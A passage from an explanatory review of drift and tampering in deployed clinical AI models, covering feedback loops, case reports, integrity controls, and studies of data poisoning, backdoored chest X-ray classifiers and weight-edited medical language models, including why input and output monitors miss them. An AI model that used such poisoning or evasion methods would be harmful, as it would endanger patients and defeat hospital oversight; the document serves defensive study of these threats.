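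Retraining the model, the natural response to such a decline, can harm patients. In the example, a model retrained on the new records would learn that patients like the 170 have a 24% risk. If the alert threshold is 30%, it would stop flagging them, staff would stop treating them early, and 47% would go into shock. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger for a sepsis model. Any rule that automatically triggers retraining when measured performance falls carries the same danger, unless someone first checks whether treatment explains the fall.

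Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model used to decide who may have ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, but the hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is above 10%. Such patients go without ECMO and die, and a retrained model predicts that they have no chance of survival.

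van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a harmful model can keep or even improve its AUROC after deployment. Their example is a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer and now uses predicted survival to reserve it for patients with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the people who would gain most.

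Suppose the two groups are equal in size and that, with radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months. The AUROC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 30%, and the AUROC rises to 0.70. The monitoring dashboard would show an improvement even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours died within six months.

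They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. If patients with a predicted risk of 30% still have the event 30% of the time, acting on the prediction has not helped them. The proof covers a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. It concerns models meant to change the outcome they predict, so it would not apply to a model that identifies a disease the patient already has.

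A related problem arises when people supply the labels. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a clinical AI system that influenced how staff classified cases. Those classifications then became part of the retraining data and affected how well the next version appeared to perform. The review suggests testing later versions on separate cases that people labelled independently.

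There are several ways to get a truer measure, all of them imperfect:

- **Withhold some predictions at random.** Outcomes in those patients show how well the model predicts, but once alerts are part of normal care, withholding them may put patients at risk. The trial around BEACON provides a comparison of this kind for a limited time, because intensive care units in it alternate between periods with and without alerts.
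- **Estimate how many events treatment prevented.** In the example, adding the 40 prevented cases to the 40 observed ones restores the true positive predictive value of 80 in 170. Ansari and colleagues derive corrections of this kind for sensitivity and specificity too. They work well in simulation but require a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and they apply only to models that make one prediction per patient and influence care only through alerts. BEACON, with a new prediction every five minutes, would not qualify.
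- **Watch the patients without alerts.** In the example, 20 of 830 unflagged patients go into shock with or without the treatment. A rise in that number is a warning that successful treatment cannot explain, provided that staff do not treat the absence of an alert as a reason to relax.
- **Track deaths and other harms directly.** Fosset and colleagues call this clinical impact monitoring. It shows whether patients are still doing well, but it is slow and cannot separate the model's contribution from everything else that has changed.

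This problem also complicates Kopanitsa's results. Systems A and B, which prompted staff to act, lost the most calibration. Their slopes fell below 1 and their intercepts below 0, roughly as they would if staff had successfully treated high-risk patients. Kopanitsa acknowledges this kind of feedback but did not model it, so some of the apparent decline could reflect benefit to patients. The decline was also linked to missing and late inputs, so feedback is unlikely to explain all of it.

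Operational signals are less exposed to the problem because software records them when the model runs, before treatment can change the outcome. But the model can still affect them. If BEACON's alarms prompt lactate tests, the number of patients with old results depends partly on how many alarms it gives.

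## Case reports: how drift was missed or caught

Hospitals and researchers have also published accounts of single incidents in which a change in the data disrupted a clinical model. In some, nobody was monitoring the model, or staff were monitoring the wrong measure. In others, an alarm came late, or a warning led to no action. These accounts can show how a fault arises but not how common it is, because unnoticed faults go unreported. The people who write them also tend to work in places that monitor their models closely. The chair of the committee that switched off Michigan's sepsis alerts co-wrote the letter about them, and several Clalit employees co-wrote the account of Clalit's successful alarm.

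### Nobody was watching

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In response to complaints from nurses, the University of Michigan's AI committee switched off the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital's first Covid-19 admission. Neither *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* nor the study of 24 hospitals by Wong and colleagues mentions an automated monitor, so the nurses apparently detected the change themselves.

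The 24 hospitals belong to four health systems, including Michigan's. Together they had these daily figures:

| Week, relative to the first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
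| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

At first the number of alerts hardly changed, but the share of patients with an alert rose because the hospitals were emptying. If Michigan followed the average, a chart of that share would have shown a clear rise, to 15%, in the week before the committee acted. Output monitoring might therefore have helped staff notice the problem about a week earlier, though it would not have shown the cause.

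Part of the rise came from a change in who was in hospital. If none of the patients who left had been triggering alerts, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the 6,634 patients who remained. The actual share was 21%, because the number of alerts had also risen by 43%. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts could have been a poor fit, since many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. Neither publication measured harm to patients from the surplus alerts or from the loss of useful ones after the switch-off.

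Drift may not be the whole explanation, because the model also performed poorly long after the first wave. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. An alert appeared at some point in 41% of visits by septic patients, but sensitivity was 14.7% when the researchers counted only alerts within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes. The pandemic may have made a weak model's faults more obvious to nurses.

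The switch-off was also temporary. Michigan resumed live alerts from the original model before moving to the second version in November 2024, according to Wong and colleagues' validation of that version.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler fault in a trial of Mia, a commercial AI that reads mammograms. The trial ran at the NHS Grampian screening service in north-east Scotland between February and October 2023. Two people read every woman's images as usual, and if Mia flagged a woman they had cleared, staff looked at her images again. An old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached Mia.

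This may not have been drift, since the error could have been there from the first day, but operational signals can still reveal this kind of fault. Staff could have compared the number of women screened each day with the number of examinations Mia received, and the size of the loss suggests that nobody was doing so.

All the women had the normal two readings, and the readers found cancer at about the same rate in those whose images went missing as in the others. But the additional reviews found 11 more cancers among the 10,889 women whose images Mia read. At that rate, they would have found four or five more among the women whose images went missing.

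### Watching the wrong measure

In breast screening, the recall rate is the share of women called back for further tests. Before the Scottish trial, researchers ran an earlier version of Mia on stored mammograms from 55,916 women screened by the same service between 2016 and 2019. Mia ranked the images very well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the threshold its manufacturer had set in advance, it would have recalled 48% of the women, while the service recalled 5%.

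The manufacturer used some of the local images to calculate a new threshold, which exposed another problem. On four of the five mammography machines, Mia's recall rate had jumped, on a different date for each machine. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
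| Mia, with the new threshold | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

Mia had not changed, and the human readers were about as accurate as before. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* helps explain the difference. Mammography machines process each image to suit the human eye, such as by reducing noise and sharpening edges. Companies mostly design their AI for these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed ones for long. An upgrade can therefore improve the picture for a radiologist, or leave it looking much the same, while changing the numbers an AI receives.

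The researchers used stored images, so no woman was affected. In live use, Mia would have flagged about 2,400 of the 10,256 women screened after the upgrades, even at its lowest monthly rate after an upgrade. At its highest rate before an upgrade, it would have flagged about 1,350. Setting separate thresholds for the old and new machine software lowered the overall recall rate to 13%, and Mia still detected 277 of 303 cancers that screening had found.

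The AUROC would not have revealed the problem with the original threshold, and the human readers' work would not have revealed the effect of the upgrade. The rise was so large that staff in a live service would soon have noticed the extra work. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because staff might welcome the lighter workload while the AI missed cancers. In Bern, the developers' test before deployment had a similar blind spot for old laboratory results.

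For the 2023 trial, the service paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines. This was sensible for a seven-month study, but a hospital cannot put off upgrades indefinitely. For routine use, de Vries and colleagues suggest monitoring that could include breast phantoms, artificial breasts that staff can image repeatedly. If the AI's score for the same phantom changes after an upgrade, the machine is the likely cause, because the phantom has stayed the same.

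*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment of Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites, where its results did not influence care. The team had chosen the threshold using images from 2016, but the deployment took place in 2023. After about two weeks, they reviewed the first results, found that the recall rate was too high, and raised the threshold.

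| Recall rate | AI, original threshold | First human reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First human reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

By then the AI had read 3,678 women's images at the original threshold. The AUROC stayed at 0.98, so again it did not reveal the problem. Counting missed cancers would have helped little so early, because screening found cancer in only about 0.8% of the women, or roughly 29 in this group. With 29 cancers, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 90% is about 11 percentage points. The margin of error on the recall rate was only about one point, because every woman counted towards it.

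Changing the threshold only partly fixed the problem, since at one service the AI still recalled more than twice as many women as the human reader. The recall rate can also change for harmless reasons. In older data from five UK screening services, human first readers recalled 11.8% of women attending for the first time but 5.5% of all women, so an influx of first-time attenders could be mistaken for a fault. Kelly and colleagues found large variation from week to week, which would make a smaller drift hard to detect.

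In the same older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on the older Lorad Selenia. NHS Grampian also had the newer model, so two AI products from different companies may have reacted to similar changes in the images. However, the groups of women imaged on the two machines could also have differed.

### Alarms that came late

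Drift in the veterans' risk algorithm took the longest to discover. The algorithm's performance worsened most noticeably during the pandemic, but Kolla and colleagues did not publish their analysis until 2025. The study found that the drift also shifted a measure the Veterans Health Administration uses to judge the quality of palliative care, but it did not show that any patients were harmed.

This can happen because the measure relies on the algorithm to identify high-risk patients. Suppose a hospital gives palliative care to 40 of the 100 patients the algorithm puts in the high-risk group. If drift adds 25 healthier patients to the group who don't need palliative care, the hospital's figure falls from 40% to 32%, although nobody's care has changed. Managers could then spend time trying to fix a palliative care service that is working properly.

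Clalit Health Services in Israel detected data drift much sooner. Its model uses 48 inputs to predict whether a patient will need a hospital stay within a year. Nurses use the predictions to decide which chronically ill patients to follow up first, at intervals of six months to two years. One input is the patient's last result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Clalit's laboratories switched to a new LDH test kit in March 2023. Monitoring of the model's inputs raised an alarm in mid-2023, and staff traced it to the new kit.

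A check for impossible values would probably have missed this. In *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, Li and Plebani (2026) explain that a laboratory result depends on the method, the reagent batch and the instrument. A model trained on results from one method may do worse on results from another, even if the test has the same name and unit.

The alarm took about three months, perhaps because the model uses each patient's latest result, which could be from the old kit until the patient is tested again. Suppose the new kit reads 20% higher and a tenth of patients are tested each month. After one month, the average of all patients' latest results would be only about 2% higher. A monitor that tracked only new results would detect the change sooner.

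Three months was still much faster than waiting for outcomes. The model predicts hospital stays over the following year, so Clalit could not have fully scored the first predictions made after the switch until March 2024, about nine months after the input alarm.

The benefit to patients was probably small. Noori and colleagues simulated the model's predictions with and without a correction for the new kit. They report that after 18 months, "absolute risk scores" had shifted by more than 0.1% in nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1% in about 1% of patients. These shifts are most naturally read as percentage points, so a shift of more than 1% would move a risk of 12% above 13% or below 11%. If they were percentages of the score itself, a 1% shift would move 12% only to 12.12%, which would make no practical difference.

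On either reading, the drift would have changed follow-up only for patients close to a cut-off, and the simulation did not test whether it changed anyone's care. Noori and colleagues say that such drifts could lead to clinically meaningful errors, but the LDH figures do not show any. Their further claim that the same change in a more important input could have mattered more is better justified.

Clalit's case is therefore good evidence that input monitoring can detect a real laboratory change before outcomes are available, but it does not show that the monitoring prevented harm. Telling the people who maintained the model about the switch might have been quicker, since Clalit organised it centrally and someone knew the date in advance. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that hospitals routinely identify such changes in equipment and testing and check the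 model's outputs when they occur.

The Clalit account describes one alarm that led to a real change. To judge how much work input monitoring creates, a hospital also needs to know how many alarms lead to nothing. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* covers a laboratory that uses AI to look for leukaemia cells remaining after treatment. Between May and November 2024, the monitor flagged 26 of 874 samples, about one a week, and staff found that most were unusual individual samples. The laboratory's rule was to declare a drift only if at least five samples from the same day deviated in the same direction, which never happened. This rule kept the workload small, but six months without a declared drift cannot show whether it would catch a real one in time.

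### Warnings that led to no action

Before the 2023 trial in Scotland, the manufacturer of Mia advised the team to recalibrate Mia. Governance rules and a lack of time prevented this, so the team used thresholds from the earlier stored images. Mia then flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study.

Each study included so many women that sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. De Vries and colleagues suggest natural variation in recall rates or a change in the machines' software before the trial began. Mia had also moved from version 2 to version 3, so the cause remains uncertain. The decision seems to have done little harm. Staff had to review 1,345 women's images again, but 63% of these reviews took 30 seconds or less, and they led to the 11 additional cancer diagnoses.

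Several studies had found that the original Epic sepsis model ranked patients poorly and gave badly calibrated risks. Epic released a replacement in 2022, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025. When Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems, the newer one did better on every measure at every site. Some organisations may have had good reasons to wait, since the original's AUROC was 0.84 at one site, though only 0.65 at another. A hospital would need to test the model on its own patients to know how well it performs there.

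Staff in Michigan and London acted within weeks, partly because the people who received the warning had the authority to switch off the alerts or change the threshold. The Clalit account does not cover what happened after the investigation. Staff there may have corrected the LDH values, retrained the model or decided that the effect was too small to matter.

### Why recalls and adverse-event reports rarely identify drift

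Michigan learned of its problem from nurses, London from a planned review, and Clalit from its own software. A national register of product recalls or adverse events would be a poor substitute for any of these, partly because few people report problems with medical devices. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* concludes that such reports are therefore unlikely to be enough for monitoring AI.

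Even a careful report may not reveal drift, because it describes one patient, while drift is a pattern across many. Suppose a model misses 20 of every 100 septic patients and, after a laboratory changes its methods, misses 25. Nothing distinguishes the five additional patients from the 20 it would have missed anyway. If staff report one in 20 missed cases, the register receives an average of 1 report per 100 septic patients before the change and 1.25 after it. Nobody would notice such a small increase. Even someone who suspected a covariate shift could not record it as such in the US database.

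Product recalls have a different limitation, because they are meant to correct faulty products. In Scotland, Mia had not changed when its recall rate jumped, and people could read the upgraded machines' images just as well as before. Each manufacturer might not have found a fault in its own product. The problem came from using the two products together, which only the screening service could see.

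The evidence may also be gone by the time someone investigates. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system that monitored chest X-ray AI at two sites and kept the raw monitoring data for 30 days. The researchers collected one site's study data after the 30 days had passed, so they could not report on that site's input quality or AI outputs. A hospital that learns of a missed lung cancer six months later would have the same problem unless it had kept the model's inputs and outputs for longer.

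Incident reports are least likely to reveal missed disease when an AI works alone. An audit can compare the AI's findings with radiologists' when both read the same X-rays, but nobody else looks at the X-rays an AI clears by itself, and a patient with a missed tumour may not return for months. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal. If one in 200 of these contained a missed abnormality that a radiologist would recognise, reading 600 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

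## Security research: telling tampering from drift

None of the incidents described so far seems to have involved an attacker, yet several began as suddenly as an attack might. Mia's recall rate jumped on a particular date for each of four mammography machines, and the jumps coincided with routine software upgrades. Staff who followed the May 2025 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies would have suspected tampering. The agencies advise that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be data drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to come from someone trying to compromise the model. They reason that attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and by a large amount.

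### The gradual-or-abrupt rule

The agencies' first example of drift, a data pipeline that switches from miles to kilometres, breaks the rule because the change happens between one record and the next. A laboratory that starts reporting glucose in a different unit causes an equally sudden change. Researchers who study data streams, in which models learn from a continuous flow of records, have long treated sudden change as ordinary. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes three natural forms of drift: sudden change, change through intermediate stages, and alternation between old and new patterns until the old one disappears. It gives a damaged sensor as an example of rapid change.

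How fast a change looks also depends on how the hospital calculates the input. Clalit's laboratories made a single, central switch to their new LDH kit, but the model's "last result" input kept drifting for 18 months. Someone who charted only new test results, rather than the model's input, would probably have seen a jump instead of slow drift and, under the rule, suspected an attack.

In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) warn that an attacker could also add harmful samples to a data stream gradually, so that the model absorbs them before anyone notices. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) describes attackers who learn how a detection system behaves and then hide their trail. It points out that most drift detectors assume changes in the data are unrelated to the model in use.

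Even if most attacks were abrupt, most abrupt changes would probably still be harmless. Suppose a hospital sees ten abrupt and ten gradual harmless changes a year, suffers one attack every ten years, and four in five attacks are abrupt. It would then average 0.08 abrupt attacks a year against 10 abrupt harmless changes, so an abrupt change would have about a 0.8% chance of being an attack. For a gradual change, the chance would be about 0.2%. An abrupt change is therefore four times as likely as a gradual one to be an attack, but an upgrade or a new test kit is still a much more likely cause.

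Standard detectors do not settle the matter either. Korycki and Krawczyk write that existing ones cannot distinguish real drift from a malicious imitation, because they measure how different two sets of data are and not what the new data contain. Nwokoye and colleagues corrupted the training data of several models that learn continuously from the network traffic of internet-connected devices. They then counted the alarms from a detector that tracks the spacing between a model's errors. Two of their results show the problem:

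| Model and type of corruption | Share of training data corrupted | Accuracy | Drift alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree, wrong labels | None | 94% | 13 |
| | 40% | 94% | 13 |
| | All | 6% | 10 |
| Ensemble (Leveraging Bagging), noisy inputs | None | 89% | 0 |
| | 40% | 61% | 24 |
| | All | 94% | 0 |

The single tree set off 13 alarms on clean data and fewer when every label was wrong. The ensemble set off alarms when its accuracy fell, but none when all its inputs were noisy and it still performed well. The detector responded to patterns of error, whatever their cause. The data were not medical, and the tree's precision and recall suggest that it gave nearly every record the same answer. The exact counts therefore matter less than the lack of a consistent link between alarms and tampering.

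The rule is still useful for deciding how to investigate. An abrupt change has a date, which staff can compare with the dates of software upgrades, new test kits and coding changes. If they find a match, they can ask whoever made the change to confirm it. If nobody can explain the change, staff should tell the security team quickly. Staff should ask the same questions about a gradual change, although the answers are harder to find without a date. In both cases, staff need to know whether someone with the authority to change the data did so, which they cannot determine from the speed of the change.

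### What integrity controls check

Integrity controls address that question more directly. A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one digit of the file changes the code. A digital signature combines the hash with a secret key, so the recipient can check who signed the data and whether anyone has altered them since. A provenance record lists where data came from and every later change. The agencies recommend keeping this record in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them. Access controls limit who can change the data.

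None of these controls tests whether a value is correct. Suppose a patient's potassium is 4.0 millimoles per litre, which is normal. After a software update, the laboratory's system sends potassium in milligrams per decilitre, but the hospital's system still reads it as millimoles per litre, so the result arrives as 15.6. The hash matches because nobody altered the message on the way, and the signature is valid because the laboratory did send it. The provenance record correctly names the laboratory, which has permission to send results. A range check that rejects any potassium above 10 would stop the value.

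Now suppose an intruder intercepts a dangerously high potassium result of 6.8 and changes it to 4.2. The range check passes because 4.2 is a normal level, but the signature check fails. A hospital needs both kinds of check because each catches an error that the other misses. The agencies acknowledge part of the signature check's limitation when they discuss content credentials, which attach a signed history to an image or other file. They note that this history helps people judge whether the content is authentic but cannot by itself show that it is true.

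Whether a change was authorised and whether it shows up in the distribution of the data are separate matters, and medicine offers cases of every combination:

| | Visible in the distribution | Invisible in the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised change** | The laboratory starts sending potassium in a new unit, and the average result roughly quadruples | The hospital adopts a treatment that halves the death rate but is not among the model's inputs |
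| **Unauthorised change** | An intruder overwrites a day's glucose results with normal values | An intruder swaps the potassium results of two patients |

Input monitoring can catch the new unit and the overwritten glucose results, but staff cannot tell from it which was an attack. Swapping two patients' results leaves every average and count unchanged, but a signature covering both the patient's identity and the result would expose the swap. The new treatment passes every input and integrity check.

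Insiders are harder to fit into this scheme. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) consider them the most feasible source of data poisoning in healthcare, because radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators all handle future training data as part of their jobs. A malicious change by one of them would be unapproved, but it would have real credentials and a valid signature. A provenance record therefore wouldn't show that the change was wrong, though it could help investigators find out later who made it.

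### Experiments with corrupted medical data

The best-known experiment on poisoned medical text, by Alber, Yang and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary from AHRQ PSNet, describes a simulated attack in which they planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to TechSpot, they first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information on one of three medical topics. The resulting models produced more misinformation on that topic and more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

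They then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that would do harm. When it made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that, at the same share, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text a language model learns from) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This increase is more informative than the 7% figure, because a model trained on clean text also makes mistakes.

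The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works. The researchers proposed checking a model's statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. Because this method checks what the model writes, it can work even if nobody knows which training documents were false. It is much less suited to a sepsis score or an X-ray reading, which contains no statement to look up.

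Medical images can hide a fault even more completely. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, trained small networks to recognise pneumonia in a public set of low-resolution chest X-rays. Some of the training images carried a hidden mark and a false label. The aim was a backdoor, a fault that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever the mark is present and leaves it working normally otherwise. Tamang repeated each test five times:

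| Share of training images poisoned | Marked images given the false answer | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 100% | 75.6% |

One per cent of this training set is only about 47 images. A hospital that tested the resulting model on ordinary X-rays would have found nothing wrong, since it was, if anything, slightly more accurate than the clean model. At 10%, the average accuracy was lower, but it varied greatly between runs.

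Tamang also tested two ways of finding the poisoned images by examining how the trained network represents its training data. The first flags images that stand out along the main direction of variation within a diagnosis. The second divides the images with each label into two clusters and flags the smaller one if it is suspiciously small. On the X-rays, clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every level of poisoning.

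On a set of everyday photographs with 10% poisoned, however, it found none of the poisoned images, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. It probably failed because it flags a cluster only if the cluster contains at most 35% of the images with that label, a limit that keeps it from flagging part of every clean group. Each of the ten categories originally held about 5,000 images. Poisoning added another 5,000 to one category, so half of that category was poisoned and neither half was under the limit. A clean result from such a tool is therefore reassuring only if poisoned images would be a small minority of their category. The other method did little better than chance.

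Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a model, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. They argue that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. Training usually involves several passes through the data, so three to five passes over 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures, however many clean samples there are. If they are right, this weakens the agencies' recommendation to add clean data until the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones and the model "forgets" them.

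It would also make poisoning too small for the usual drift tests to detect. In a training set of a million records, 250 poisoned records are 0.025%. Even if each one differed from normal by four standard deviations on some input, the average of that input would move by only 0.001 standard deviations, a twentieth of the smallest change that a test on 10,000 patients would detect.

These studies show that poisoning can work, but not how often anyone attempts it. Many experiments in the review used standard non-medical laboratory datasets. Abtahi and colleagues also construct eight attack scenarios for hospitals and estimate that many of them would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months or longer. They state that the scenarios are hypothetical and the delays are expert judgments, so a hospital shouldn't treat those figures as measured detection times.

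### Why live monitoring misses corrupted training data

Corrupting the training data before deployment changes how the model responds to normal inputs. It doesn't change the patient data the model later receives, so input monitoring has nothing unusual to detect. If the hospital also uses the corrupted training set as its reference data, the monitor's baseline will include the corruption.

Output monitoring has a similar weakness when a backdoor responds only to rare cases. If one X-ray in 5,000 contains the hidden mark, a hospital that takes 4,000 X-rays a month would see fewer than ten marked images a year, far too few to alter the distribution of scores or the AUROC. Performance monitoring could reveal a model that is worse for many patients, but a monitor that checks only for a decline will not raise an alert if the model has been equally bad since its first day.

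Someone could also tamper with the finished model without changing the data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment in which researchers altered 1.1% of a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This planted false medical facts in the model, which kept its performance on other medical tasks. The researchers tested the attack with a set of 1,025 false facts. Monitoring the inputs would not reveal this kind of tampering. Changing any weight changes the model file's hash, however, so a hospital could record the hash of the approved file and check it each time the model starts. This would not help if the weights were already corrupt when the hospital approved them.

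### When retraining lets corrupted data in

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data, which is why the agencies recommend regular updates. But each update can also train the model on bad data. In the Toronto replay, drift alarms triggered retraining on the previous 60 days of records. If a hospital automated retraining in this way, anyone able to distort the inputs could set off an alarm and cause the model to be retrained on the distorted records.

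Korycki and Krawczyk, writing about data streams in general, warn that false data imitating drift can make a model adapt when nothing real has changed. If the false data arrive during real drift, they can slow the adaptation or push it in the wrong direction. Experts may also waste time labeling them, because unfamiliar cases look like the most useful ones to label. A group of false records that are consistent with one another is especially hard to filter out, since none looks like an isolated outlier.

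Retraining can go wrong even without an attacker. Suppose a hospital's new scales send weights in pounds for two months, while the model reads them as kilograms. The monitor raises an alarm, and the hospital retrains the model on those two months of data. The alarm stops because the model has learned that a typical man weighs 150. When an engineer corrects the scales, the same man's weight arrives as 68, and the model makes predictions for him as if he weighed 68 pounds, or 31 kilograms. Finding the cause before retraining would have prevented this second error.

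The agencies advise cleaning the data before every round of training, including searching it for anomalies, and treating new data and user feedback with the same care as the original training set. They also recommend checking the training database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, staff should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. These steps are sensible, but an anomaly search may remove the patients the model most needs to learn from, such as Covid-19 patients in early 2020, whose X-rays would have looked anomalous.

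Another proposal, from Abtahi and colleagues, is to run a new version of a model alongside its predecessors and other companies' products, and have radiologists review the cases on which the models disagree. If the new version suddenly disagrees with the older ones mainly about one group of patients, something may have gone wrong in training. It could equally have adapted correctly, so someone still has to find out which version is right. Abtahi and colleagues describe the approach as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost. It also cannot expose a fault that all the models share.

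Nwokoye and colleagues tested a defence called adversarial training, which deliberately adds corrupted examples so that the model learns to cope with them. They highlight one model that reached 91% accuracy although every original training label was wrong. The full results for that model are much less encouraging:

| Share of labels corrupted | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
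|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 11% |
| 40% | 29% | 15% |
| All | 6% | 91% |

The defence helped only in the extreme case and ruined the model when there was no attack. A hospital is far more likely to have mostly correct labels, so it would be safer without this version of the defence.

Testing each new version on a fixed set of trusted cases is a more practical safeguard. It would catch a retrained model that had become generally worse, such as one that had learned the wrong unit for weight. Tamang's X-ray results show that it could still miss a backdoor, so staff also need to examine the recent records where the stakes justify the effort. All these checks take time, and meanwhile patients depend on a model that may already have drifted. Keeping the previous version lets the hospital undo a faulty update, but it doesn't solve that problem.

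### Monitoring logs are patient data

Records of individual predictions can help detect tampering as well as drift. Noori and colleagues note that MedLog records can show whether a model became worse after retraining on corrupted data. But the records may also contain patients' identities, clinical details and traces of how individual clinicians behaved. Monitoring can therefore create a second collection of sensitive data that needs as much protection as the medical record.

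The risk often comes from poor configuration. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in medical language models, warns that logging systems often capture details such as medication lists, allergies and other illnesses. Someone who obtained detailed logs might also work out whether a particular person's records were used to train the model, or use the logged inputs and outputs to copy the model.

Noori and colleagues recommend encryption, role-based access, and pseudonyms in place of patients' names. A log can also hold a pointer to a result instead of the result itself. In Bern, each entry pointed to the relevant cells of the hospital's database, so a stolen log would have been less useful to someone without access to that database. This works only as long as the hospital does not delete or overwrite the original values.

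Deleting logs quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence, as happened when the chest X-ray monitoring service lost one site's data after 30 days. If poisoning takes 6 to 12 months to discover, a 30-day limit would leave investigators with little evidence. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping summaries for a long time and detailed records for a shorter one, with fuller logging after a major update. Privacy law can also complicate the analysis. Abtahi and colleagues write that US and European rules allow hospitals to process data for legitimate security purposes, but that most institutions avoid large searches for anomalies across identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

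Some of the most useful monitoring needs very little of this information. A daily count of missing lactate results, or the share of patients with an alert, contains no names and can stay on file for years. A hospital could keep such counts for every model and reserve detailed logs for the models whose errors could seriously harm patients.

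## Rules and surveys: what monitoring is required and what is done

Most rules on medical software make the manufacturer responsible for monitoring it, but the hospital usually holds the data that would reveal drift. A manufacturer won't know that a laboratory has switched test kits unless someone tells it, and it rarely learns which patients turned out to have sepsis. Hospitals have fewer duties under these rules, and the monitoring that hospitals report is much less thorough than regulators recommend.

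### Which software the US rules cover

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that helps clinicians make decisions if it meets four conditions, which two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), set out in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitoring equipment.
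- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
- It offers a health professional options or recommendations without directing the decision.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued the current version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) on 29 January 2026, replacing one from about three weeks earlier. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, says the January changes let more products reach the market without FDA review. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions.

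Urgency often decides which side of the line a model falls on, as these pairs from the FDA's own examples show:

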